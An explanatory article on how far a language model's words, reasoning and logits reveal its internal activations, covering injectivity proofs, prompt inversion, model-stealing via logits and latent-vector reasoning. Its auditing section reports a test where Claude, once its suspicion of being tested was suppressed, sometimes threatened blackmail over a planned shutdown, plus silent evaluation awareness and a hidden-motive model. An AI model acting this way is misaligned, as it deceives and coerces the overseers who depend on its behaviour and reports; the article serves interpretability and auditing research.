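# What a language model's verbal reports can and cannot reveal about its internal states

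## Internal states, words and the question of what a report preserves

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. In between, it works only with numbers. At each stage of its computation, the model holds a vector, or long list of numbers, for each piece of the text. Researchers call each of these vectors an activation. The activations for all stages and all pieces together make up the model's full internal state.

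Few people can learn anything from the several thousand numbers that make up a model's internal state, so those who want to understand it usually turn to words. They ask the model to explain itself, read the reasoning it writes before an answer, or train a second model to put the numbers into English. A verbal report is any text offered as a description of an internal state. How much of the state a report preserves, and whether the report is true, are partly mathematical questions and partly experimental ones.

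### From a prompt to the next word

A model given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" first cuts it into tokens, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) defines as words, word fragments and special characters. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. In Ministral 3, a family of openly released models from the French company Mistral, this vocabulary has 131,072 entries, according to a comparison of model families in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026); an earlier Mistral model from 2023 had 32,000.

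The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that in the mid-sized Ministral, which has 8 billion parameters, each list holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 34 layers of computation. At the start, the list for "spins" is the same as it would be in a sentence about washing machines. The layers then change it according to the context.

Each layer does two things, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as two additions. If $x_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ when it enters layer $l$, then

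$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information only from the current and earlier positions. Nothing available at "animal" can therefore single out a spider, because "spins webs" comes later. The feed-forward step (FFN) processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that every layer reads from and writes to. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

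The prompt has eleven words. If each is one token, the residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter Ministral takes on 11 × 34 × 4,096 values, or about 1.5 million, as the model processes the prompt.

Some of what those numbers encode appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports an experiment with this same prompt on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used a tool that turns an activation into a ranked list of the words it tends, on average, to make the model produce. In the middle layers, "spider" appeared on the list. When they swapped the direction in the residual stream that stands for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". The model was therefore using the unspoken word to calculate its answer, since editing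 a by-product would not have changed the result. This example is favourable, but across 50 prompts with a hidden middle step, similar swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

At the last layer the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix. The result is one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. A function known as softmax converts them to probabilities. With $z_k$ for the logit of token $k$,

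$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The number $T$ is the sampling temperature, which the user or operator sets. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The program draws one token from this distribution, here most likely "8", appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token. A reader sees the "8" but none of the 1.5 million internal numbers.

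### One-to-one and many-to-one

A thermometer that rounds to whole degrees shows 21 whether the room is at 20.6 °C or 21.4 °C. This rounding is many-to-one, or non-injective, meaning that it sends some different inputs to the same output. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit without rounding is injective, because different temperatures always give different numbers, so one can always convert back. In symbols, $f$ is injective if $f(x) = f(y)$ only when $x = y$.

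The fibre of the reading 21 is the set of all temperatures that produce it, from 20.5 °C up to but not including 21.5 °C. Each temperature belongs to exactly one fibre, so someone who sees only the display learns which fibre the temperature is in, but not where in the fibre it lies. This loss doesn't matter for choosing a jumper. A doctor, though, would want to tell 37.5 °C from 38.4 °C, and a fever thermometer that rounds the same way shows both as 38.

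The same reasoning applies when an internal state replaces the temperature and a verbal report replaces the reading. The fibre of a report is the set of all internal states that would produce the same text. For a one-token output like "8", this set is enormous. It can contain states that arise from "Four plus four is", from a question about the legs of a scorpion, and from the web-spinning prompt. A long and detailed report could have a much smaller fibre, but how small has to be measured or proved.

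With sampling, one state can produce different reports on different draws. A reader could still recover the state from any of these reports, unless a different state can produce the same text, in which case recovery is impossible in principle.

### Four kinds of verbal report

Verbal reports differ in who writes them, when, and with access to what.

A direct self-report is a model's statement about its own present state or workings. For example, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 whether its sampling temperature was high or low. With the temperature at 0.5, a low setting, the model estimated that it was "relatively low" because its recent answers had been consistent and focused. With the temperature at 1.5, it wrote, in noticeably odder English, that it had no temperature parameter as such. Comșa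 and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They accept the low-temperature answer as a minimal case of introspection because the setting affected the model's prose, which in turn affected its estimate.

The case is weak evidence, and it was offered as a conceptual example rather than a test of performance. With only two possible answers, a model that always guessed "low" would be right half the time. A stricter definition of "introspection" also requires the causal route from the state to the report to run inside the model. The temperature estimate fails that condition, since anyone who read the same transcript could have made the same guess.

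Reasoning written before an answer, called a chain of thought, differs from other reports because it can contribute to the answer. Each token the model writes goes back in as input, so if a model first writes that the web-spinning animal is a spider, later tokens can draw on that sentence. But a model can also take such a step without writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced an internal step that represented Texas on the way to "Austin", and when they replaced it with the corresponding pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model didn't write this intermediate step, so a model can use both written reasoning and unwritten computation, and the written reasoning need not be a record of that computation.

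An explanation given after an answer cannot have influenced that answer. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The output was six lines of verse, then a list of six steps from brainstorming to revision. The steps included having "read the poem aloud several times", which the model had no means of doing. This is a confabulation, a fluent claim with no basis in the thing it describes. Comșa and Shanahan allow that some steps can be read more charitably, since the reported choice of rhyme scheme might correspond to the way the first rhymes influenced the later lines. But they find it far more plausible that the model was imitating human writers' accounts of their work, many of which were in its training data.

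The remaining kind of report comes from a second model that receives the activation itself and describes it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses such a model, called the verbalizer. The verbalizer can still get things wrong. In one example, the activation came from a rhyming couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, and the description quoted a phrase about "my white jacket" that occurs nowhere in the couplet. Anyone can catch this kind of invented detail by checking the original text, but one about the first model's plans or suspicions would be much harder to spot.

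### Four questions that are easy to run together

Someone who has a model's parameters and all the text it has processed, including its own output so far, can rerun the computation and get the same activations, apart from small numerical differences between machines. An injectivity theorem addresses whether an activation can also be traced back to the one text that produced it. Neither direction requires the text to mention the state. For example, the web-spinning prompt produces a definite set of activations in a given model, even though it doesn't contain the word "spider".

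A reader who has only a model's report, without the prompt or the ability to rerun the model, may want to infer the model's internal state from the words, as one reads a temperature from a thermometer. Whether the words identify that state depends on the size of the report's fibre, which is the set of internal states that would produce the same words.

An explanation can be false even if its words uniquely determine the state. If a thermometer never rounds and always shows exactly three degrees too much, each temperature produces a different reading, so anyone who knows about the error can recover the exact temperature even though the display is always wrong. A report could likewise be a code that a suitable decoder can turn back into the state, although its sentences are false when read as English. This is a practical worry for natural language autoencoders, whose training rewards descriptions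 from which another model can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective forces the description's meaning to have any connection with the activation's content.

A true report can leave out much of the internal state it describes. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step route through Texas coexisted with a more direct route towards "Austin". If the model explained its answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, its report would accurately describe the first route but omit the second. Judging whether a report is complete also requires stating a level of detail, which could range from a list of the main concepts involved to the value of each of the 1.5 million numbers.

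### Reading models in order to audit them

Developers and outside evaluators want to know whether a model is pursuing an aim it doesn't disclose, or behaving well only because it has recognised a test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that people can usually read only what a model writes, and that much of its reasoning happens silently. If a model's written reports were true and complete, an auditor could answer these questions by asking it.

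There is evidence that a model's written output omits things an auditor would care about. In one simulated scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and finds a plan to shut it down, along with material it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. It never used blackmail. However, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in its internal state while it was reading the emails, before it had written anything. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns linked to this suspicion and ran the scenario again, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on a suspicion that the scenario was fake, which someone reading only the output could have missed.

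Descriptions written by a second model suggest that such silent suspicion is fairly common in testing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. The descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected an evaluation 16% of the time, though it never wrote that it did. They showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

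These percentages are counts of verbal reports, so they share the reports' uncertainty. Nobody has an independent record of what the model "believed", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure indirectly. When they rewrote test inputs to look more realistic, signs of suspicion became rarer, as expected. This result supports the comparison between settings better than it supports any single percentage.

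Anthropic also tested the plain-English descriptions of activations in a mock audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, and the auditor, an AI agent, had to identify the motive behind them. When auditors had no access to the training data that had implanted the motive, they succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% without them, even when those without them had other tools for inspecting the model's internals.

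## When the visible text determines the internal state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts essentially never leave a standard model with exactly the same activations, even if we compare only the final vector at the last token. If two prompts did produce the same activations, nobody could work out from those activations which prompt the model had read.

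The result surprised people because most parts of a language model are many-to-one, so a few dozen layers of them would seem likely to lose information. Attention blends the vectors from several positions into a weighted average, and different sets of vectors can have the same average. Normalization rescales each vector to a standard size, which removes nearly all trace of its original length.

These steps are many-to-one over all possible vectors, but a model only processes the vectors that prompts produce, and prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite list. A rounding thermometer is also many-to-one, but if a room could only ever be at 18.3, 21.4 or 25.2 °C, the rounded display would be enough to tell which. A commentary that shares the paper's title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, explains that the theorem concerns the function from prompts to vectors. It attributes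 the confusion to readers' tendency to think of a model as a function from text to text or from vectors to vectors.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $s$ be a prompt, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $r(s;\theta)$ the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. Developers choose the starting parameters at random and then train by gradient descent, which changes the parameters step by step to reduce the model's prediction error. After any finite number of steps $T$, the theorem guarantees with probability one that

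$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts that fit in the model's context window. "With probability one" leaves room for exceptions, but they are like the points on a line of zero width drawn across a dartboard. The line exists, and a randomly thrown dart has no chance of landing exactly on it.

The proof begins with the observation that a transformer computes a real-analytic function of its parameters. Such a function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Sums, products, exponentials and divisions by non-zero numbers are all real-analytic, and so is any function built by chaining them together, which covers attention, normalization and the usual feed-forward steps. ReLU, an older activation function that outputs zero for every negative input, is not real-analytic, but Nikolaou and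 colleagues found that the smoother functions modern language models use in its place are.

Now take two different prompts and measure the squared distance between their states:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The two prompts produce the same state wherever $h(\theta) = 0$. Since $h$ is real-analytic, it is either zero for every choice of parameters or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. In a toy model with a single parameter, one prompt might produce the state $\theta^2$ and another the state $\theta$. These agree only at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, and a parameter drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of equaling either value.

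To show that $h$ is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different final states. If the prompts differ in the last token, one can switch off the layers so that the final state is that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head to attend to the first mismatch and copy the token there. The final states differ in both cases, so the collision set for this pair has zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their collision sets also has zero volume.

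The result for an untrained model also holds after training, although training isn't random and could in principle move the parameters towards a collision. One step of gradient descent is the map $\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training error and $\eta$ the step size. With one parameter, the error $L = \theta^2/2$ and a step size of exactly 1, this map sends every starting point to zero, so a whole interval collapses onto a single value. A smaller step only shrinks the interval. The theorem assumes step sizes between 0 and 1, and its proof shows that such a step can stretch or squeeze a region of parameters but can't flatten it onto a set with no volume, unless the region itself has no volume. Parameters that began outside the collision set therefore stay outside it with probability one, whichever batches of training data the developer uses.

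*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, a follow-up by von Strauss (2025), extends the argument to every layer and to other smooth training methods, including the widely used Adam. It also lists cases the argument does not cover. Developers often clip large parameter updates and train in low-precision arithmetic, and either practice could break the proof. A developer can also create a collision deliberately by giving two tokens the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other does not change the internal state. The theorem therefore makes collisions very unlikely in a real model but does not quite rule them out, which is why it was worth looking for some.

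### Searching for a collision

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code through six models. They compared the last-token states for every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as two states less than $10^{-6}$ apart. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released model from Meta, was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart at the end.

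Random prompts might be too different from one another to collide, so the researchers took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, extended each one with every token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared all the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again with no collision. The sample is still tiny, since Gemma3-1B's vocabulary gives over 34 billion pairs of one-token prompts, and the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. The tests supplement the theorem with evidence that ordinary rounding and real training methods don't cause collisions for the kinds of text people write.

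### Working backwards with SIPIT

If each state belongs to just one prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for this, SIPIT, relies on the fact that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". Someone has the model and a copy of its activations at one layer, with one vector for each position. The first vector depends only on the first token, so they run the model on "a", "b" and "c" separately and find that "a" matches. They then run "a a", "a b" and "a c", and find that "a b" matches at the second position. This takes at most six trials. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ entries, it takes at most $T \times |V|$. A ten-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B would need up to 1.3 million trials, which is manageable,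 whereas there are about $10^{51}$ possible ten-token prompts.

SIPIT uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense.

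Nikolaou and colleagues argue that any company that stores or transmits activations is in effect handling its users' exact words and should protect them accordingly. The obvious defence is to add random noise to the activations before storing them. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 forms of such noise against an attacker who knew what kind of noise to expect. None left the activations both moderately useful for prediction and moderately hard to match to their prompts, so the differences between states are evidently not confined to the last few decimal places.

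### Stored numbers and real numbers

The theorem assumes that activations are real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store only a few digits. This makes collisions certain among long enough prompts. At 16 bits per number, a common format, the 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral's final vector can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different values. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the vocabulary size, $2^{17}$. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,856 tokens than possible vectors, so at least two of those prompts must produce the same vector.

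Almost all of those prompts are gibberish, so this count gives no reason to expect a collision between two real documents. The count also applies only to a single vector, since the combined size of the states at all positions grows with the prompt. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) derives a more general upper bound. If a model can't distinguish inputs closer together than $\varepsilon$, it can tell apart at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ inputs made of $m$ vectors with $d$ numbers each, where $r$ limits the size of the inputs.

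Quantization, which stores numbers even more coarsely to save memory, is the more practical concern. Its effect depends on whether one quantizes the parameters or the activations. Rounding the parameters gives a slightly different model, which still computes its activations at the original precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with parameters rounded to 4 bits, and SIPIT still recovered all 50 test prompts in both Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

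Rounding activations can make different internal states identical. Von Strauss tested this on states from up to 100,000 texts and found no collisions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers. If the two closest states are a distance $m$ apart, then moving each state by less than $m/2$ can't make any two identical. Rounding to steps of size $\delta$ moves a vector of $d$ numbers by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so collisions are impossible as long as $\delta < m/\sqrt{d}$. Von Strauss used one step size for the whole layer, set by its largest value, which is cruder than the methods engineers would normally choose. The 1,713 pairs therefore show that collisions can occur, but they are not a good estimate of how often.

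### Distinct is not the same as readable

The injectivity theorem guarantees only that different prompts produce different internal states. Similarly, if a library numbered its books in the order it bought them, each book would have its own number, but the number wouldn't indicate the book's subject. SIPIT finds the prompt by running the model repeatedly until it finds a match, so someone who uses it learns what text the model received but nothing about how the model interpreted it.

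SIPIT also needs the vector at every position. The theorem implies that the last one is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for that case to future work. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct the text approximately from the last token's activation. The researchers trained a small network to translate that activation into a form that a second language model could read, and had the second model write out the text. On 16-token Wikipedia passages, it recovered about half of the tokens. Performance collapsed when they paired activations with unrelated texts, so the second model wasn't just guessing plausible sentences.

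Recovery was worse for longer passages. On a 0-to-1 score for matching words, it fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64, although the recovered text usually kept the topic. In one example, a passage about 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards was recovered as 14 films submitted to the 80th. By the theorem, the activation almost certainly still determined the right numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a method fails to extract something about the input, missing information isn't the reason. That is correct, but information that no practical method can extract is of little use to an auditor.

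Two internal states can also differ in ways that have little effect on the model's output. Bell measured how sensitive a model's next-token prediction is to small changes in different directions of its middle-layer state. In Mistral 7B, 128 directions out of 4,096 accounted for more than 99% of the sensitivity. Across ten models, the sensitive directions held about as much of the difference between prompts as one would expect from 128 directions chosen at random. Much of what distinguishes one prompt from another therefore seems to lie in directions where a small change would barely affect the next word. However, deleting all 128 directions from Mistral 7B's state hardly changed its prediction, so sensitivity to small changes is an imperfect guide to what the model relies on.

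### States that no prompt produces

The theorem applies only to states that prompts produce, and most possible states don't come from any prompt. There are finitely many prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space.

This matters because researchers often alter activations directly. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt can produce the resulting state. The proof reuses the earlier argument, with $h$ now measuring the distance between a steered state and an ordinary one. Even if someone chooses the vector so that the steered state equals another prompt's state, the two diverge again at the next token.

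When Mishra and colleagues gave SIPIT ordinary activations from three small models, it recovered the prompts. When they gave it steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. They then forced it to accept the nearest token at each position. This mostly reconstructed the original prompt, and the model responded to the reconstruction as if it had not been steered. The steered states were therefore close to ordinary ones but did not match them. The theorem concerns exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a well-chosen prompt could come to a steered state. Still, when a model reports on a concept that researchers have injected into its activations, it is reporting on a state that almost surely no prompt would produce.

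### What a reader can reconstruct from the text

Someone who sees only a chatbot's text can work out its activations only if the text determines them. Control engineers call a system observable if its outputs over time reveal the state it started in, and reconstructible if they reveal the state it is in now. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to language models.

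A language model can be treated as a sliding window of tokens. Suppose the window holds three tokens and begins with a prompt the reader can't see. Each token the model writes enters the window and pushes out the oldest one, so after three steps the window contains only tokens that the model has written and the reader has seen. Anyone with a copy of the model can then run it on those tokens and compute the activations exactly, so the model is reconstructible once its output has filled the window. If the reader can also see the prompt, they can compute every state from the beginning.

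Modern context windows are so long that a prompt rarely drops out of them, so it matters whether the reader can see all of it. Often they can't, because companies that run chatbots usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text, and many keep it private. Liu and colleagues tested how a hidden prompt affects observability in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They placed one of 100 possible hidden tokens before an ordinary sentence from a collection of film reviews and let the model continue, always choosing the top-scoring token. Then they counted how many of the hidden tokens led to exactly the same text.

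With up to 100 tokens of output, the largest group of indistinguishable cases made up 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. The hidden tokens in such a group produced different internal states, as expected from the injectivity theorem, but the same text. A single text's fibre thus contained up to 35 of the 100 possible state trajectories. When the hidden item was an average of ten token embeddings instead of a real token, the figures were 70% and 15%.

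These figures are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2-7B from 2023. A single stray token is also a poor substitute for a page of instructions. A real system prompt affects the output much more, which makes it easier to detect, but there are also vastly more possible prompts to distinguish. The user's wording also matters. When Liu and colleagues optimized the user's input to expose the hidden token in GPT-2, the largest indistinguishable group shrank to 1% of 1,000 candidates, but never to a single candidate.

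Later work has made hidden prompts easier to guess. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to predict the previous token instead of the next one, and uses it to reconstruct a prompt from the text of the response alone. It recovers more of the original wording than earlier methods that use only the response. Readers who can see the probabilities of all possible next tokens have more information. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the injectivity proof extends to these full distributions under the same assumptions. However, a reader who has only the response can't distinguish between two prompts that led to exactly the same words.

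### Models that feed vectors back to themselves

All of this depends on the model passing information from one step to the next through tokens. A reader who has seen every word an ordinary model has written knows exactly what went into its next step. Some newer designs skip the word. In Coconut, the best-known of them, the model takes its final hidden vector and uses it directly as the next input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this vector as standing where a word's embedding would go, "except no word was ever selected". *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the procedure as

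$$h_t = F_\theta(E(x), e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $E(x)$ is the embedded prompt, $h_t$ is the hidden vector at step $t$, and $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to producing words.

This approach is appealing because a vector can hold more information than a word. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) notes that in ordinary decoding each new input must be the embedding of some token, whereas here it can be any point in a continuous space. A single vector might therefore represent several possible next steps at once, while a written chain of thought has to commit to one.

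This removes the reader's basis for reconstructing the state. The window now contains vectors that never appeared on the screen, and different sequences of vectors can produce the same words. Liu and colleagues proved that some models that feed back a vector instead of a token are neither observable nor reconstructible, but not that all such models are. In their experiments, adding a simple vector memory to existing models was enough to hide the state. Even when the reader knew the starting prompt and lacked only one setting of the memory, up to 80% of the trajectories in GPT-2 and 30% in LLaMA-2-7B produced identical text.

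The injectivity proof also doesn't cover inputs that can be arbitrary vectors, because it compares a finite list of prompts. With arbitrary vectors, no continuous function can compress ten vectors into one of the same length without sending some different inputs to the same output. SIPIT would fail at these positions too, since it looks for a matching token and there was none.

In Coconut, the prompt and the parameters together still determine the vectors, so someone who has both can rerun the model and record every vector, just as with an ordinary model. Only someone who has just the text loses the guarantee, though anyone who records the vectors still has to work out what they mean.

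Designs like this are common in research in 2026. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, groups them by whether they compress written reasoning, refine a thought over several steps, explore several paths or extend beyond text. *Tyler* (2026), for instance, inserts vectors that the user can't see into the model's context. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that existing methods typically reason with only about ten vectors. The extent of commercial use is harder to establish because companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish such details.

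Some of the designs are meant to keep a link to language. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains its model on written reasoning as well as correct answers, so that the model can put its vectors into words. *CoLT* (2026), a system that handles both images and text, trains each vector to carry the content of one part of a written chain of thought, but the model doesn't write out that reasoning when it is used.

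## From internal state to words: where different states become the same output

A reader who can't rerun a model has only its words to go on. The model turns the last layer's vector into a word by normalizing it, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, applying softmax and choosing one token. The first three steps discard very little information, but choosing a token discards nearly all that remains.

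### Normalization removes the length

The residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, so the model rescales the final vector to a standard size. Meta's Llama models do this with root-mean-square normalization, or RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, the states (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become (1.34, 0.45), because they differ only in length. States that point in different directions stay different. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the result as a sphere, since all the normalized vectors are the same distance from the origin. With $\varepsilon$ included, they fall very slightly inside the sphere, by an amount that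 depends on their original length.

GPT-2 and many other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the vector's entries before rescaling. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that this subtraction removes the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and that nothing the model does afterwards can restore it. If the vector had only two numbers, LayerNorm would preserve only which one was larger. The states (3, 1) and (5, 2), for example, would both become (1, −1). But subtracting the average from a vector of 4,096 numbers removes only one of its 4,096 dimensions.

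Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that, on average, the vectors had almost no component even along that dimension, (1, 1, …, 1). This was also true of the two models with RMSNorm, which doesn't remove that component.

The length can sometimes affect the output, though. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which write into directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. Suppose a state has a third number that the matrix ignores completely. RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 0) into (1.64, 0.55, 0), but it turns (3, 1, 10) into (0.50, 0.17, 1.65). The large third number doesn't directly affect the scores, but it shrinks the other two numbers. This moves all the scores closer together, so the model becomes less confident without changing its ranking of the tokens.

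*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this account on versions of GPT-2 with normalization removed, where the same neurons had almost no effect on the predictions. A part of the state can therefore affect the output even if the unembedding matrix doesn't read it.

### The logits preserve almost everything

In the 8-billion-parameter Ministral, the unembedding matrix turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into 131,072 scores. Since there are more scores than numbers in the vector, this step can preserve all the information, and it does as long as every change to the vector changes at least one score.

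This is easy to check in a toy model with a final state of two numbers, $(x, y)$, a vocabulary of three tokens, and no normalization. The tokens have output vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). To score a token, the model multiplies the state by the token's output vector, entry by entry, and adds the results. The scores are therefore $x$ for A, $y$ for B and $-x-y$ for C.

| State | Scores for A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Top token |
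|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, −4 | 88.0%, 11.9%, 0.08% | A |
| (5, 2) | 5, 2, −7 | 95.3%, 4.7%, 0.0006% | A |

The first two scores are the state, so anyone who sees the scores can read the state from them. The three scores always add up to zero, so they lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, which shows that the hidden vector has two dimensions. Someone who has seen the scores for (3, 1) and (5, 2) can write any other set of scores this model produces as a combination of those two.

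Two research groups used this pattern to measure the hidden vectors of models whose makers kept the size secret. They sent each model many different prompts, collected the logits, and counted how many sets they got before every new one was a combination of earlier ones. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had hidden vectors of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a further defence that perturbs the logits to make the count wrong.

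The method also tests whether the logits preserve every dimension. Carlini and colleagues tried it on six open models of known size, and its estimate was off by at most one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but appeared to have 757. At higher numerical precision all 768 were in use, but about a dozen contributed very little to the logits.

Someone who has the model's weights can therefore work back from the logits to the normalized state. An outsider can't fully do this, because the unembedding matrix is secret. Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrix for ada and babbage for less than $20, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates, and they proved that no number of queries could reveal which coordinates the model uses. If a developer rotated every internal vector and adjusted the weights to compensate, the outputs would not change. An outsider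 with all the logits could thus tell whether two final states differ, but not what numbers they contain.

### Softmax removes a constant

Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (3, 1, −4) and (13, 11, 6) both give the first token a probability of 88%.

This loses information about the state only if some change in the state would raise every score by the same amount. No such change exists in the toy model, because raising the scores of A and B by one each would lower C's score by two. The differences between the log-probabilities are therefore enough to recover the state:

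$$\log p_A - \log p_B = x - y, \qquad \log p_A - \log p_C = 2x + y.$$

For the first state these differences are 2 and 7. Adding the two equations gives $3x = 9$, so $x = 3$ and $y = 1$. For the second state the differences are 3 and 12, which give $3x = 15$, so $x = 5$ and $y = 2$.

The calculation assumes that the reader knows the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 2, the state (6, 2) gives the same probabilities as (3, 1) at a temperature of 1. The calculation also assumes that the reader can see small probabilities. In the second state, the probability of C is about six in a million, so a service that rounded to three decimal places would show it as zero, and the reader could no longer recover the state exactly. Most commercial services that reveal probabilities have shown only those of the top few tokens.

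### Choosing a token removes nearly everything else

If the program always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), both toy states produce "A". So does every other state in which $x$ is greater than $y$ and $2x + y$ is greater than zero. These states form the fibre of the report "A", an infinite wedge that covers about 30% of the plane. Liu and colleagues likewise note that infinitely many internal states of a language model could have produced any given word.

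A longer text narrows the set of internal states that could have produced it, but the remaining states can still differ in ways that matter. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with LLaMA-2-7B by optimizing a hidden vector at the start of the model's context, which they could do in less than ten minutes on an old graphics card. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, the model began with the same one-sentence definition of a large language model with or without the vector. Without the vector, it went on to describe typical uses of the technology, but with the vector it invited the user to visit a link. Someone who read only the first sentence couldn't have known whether the vector was present.

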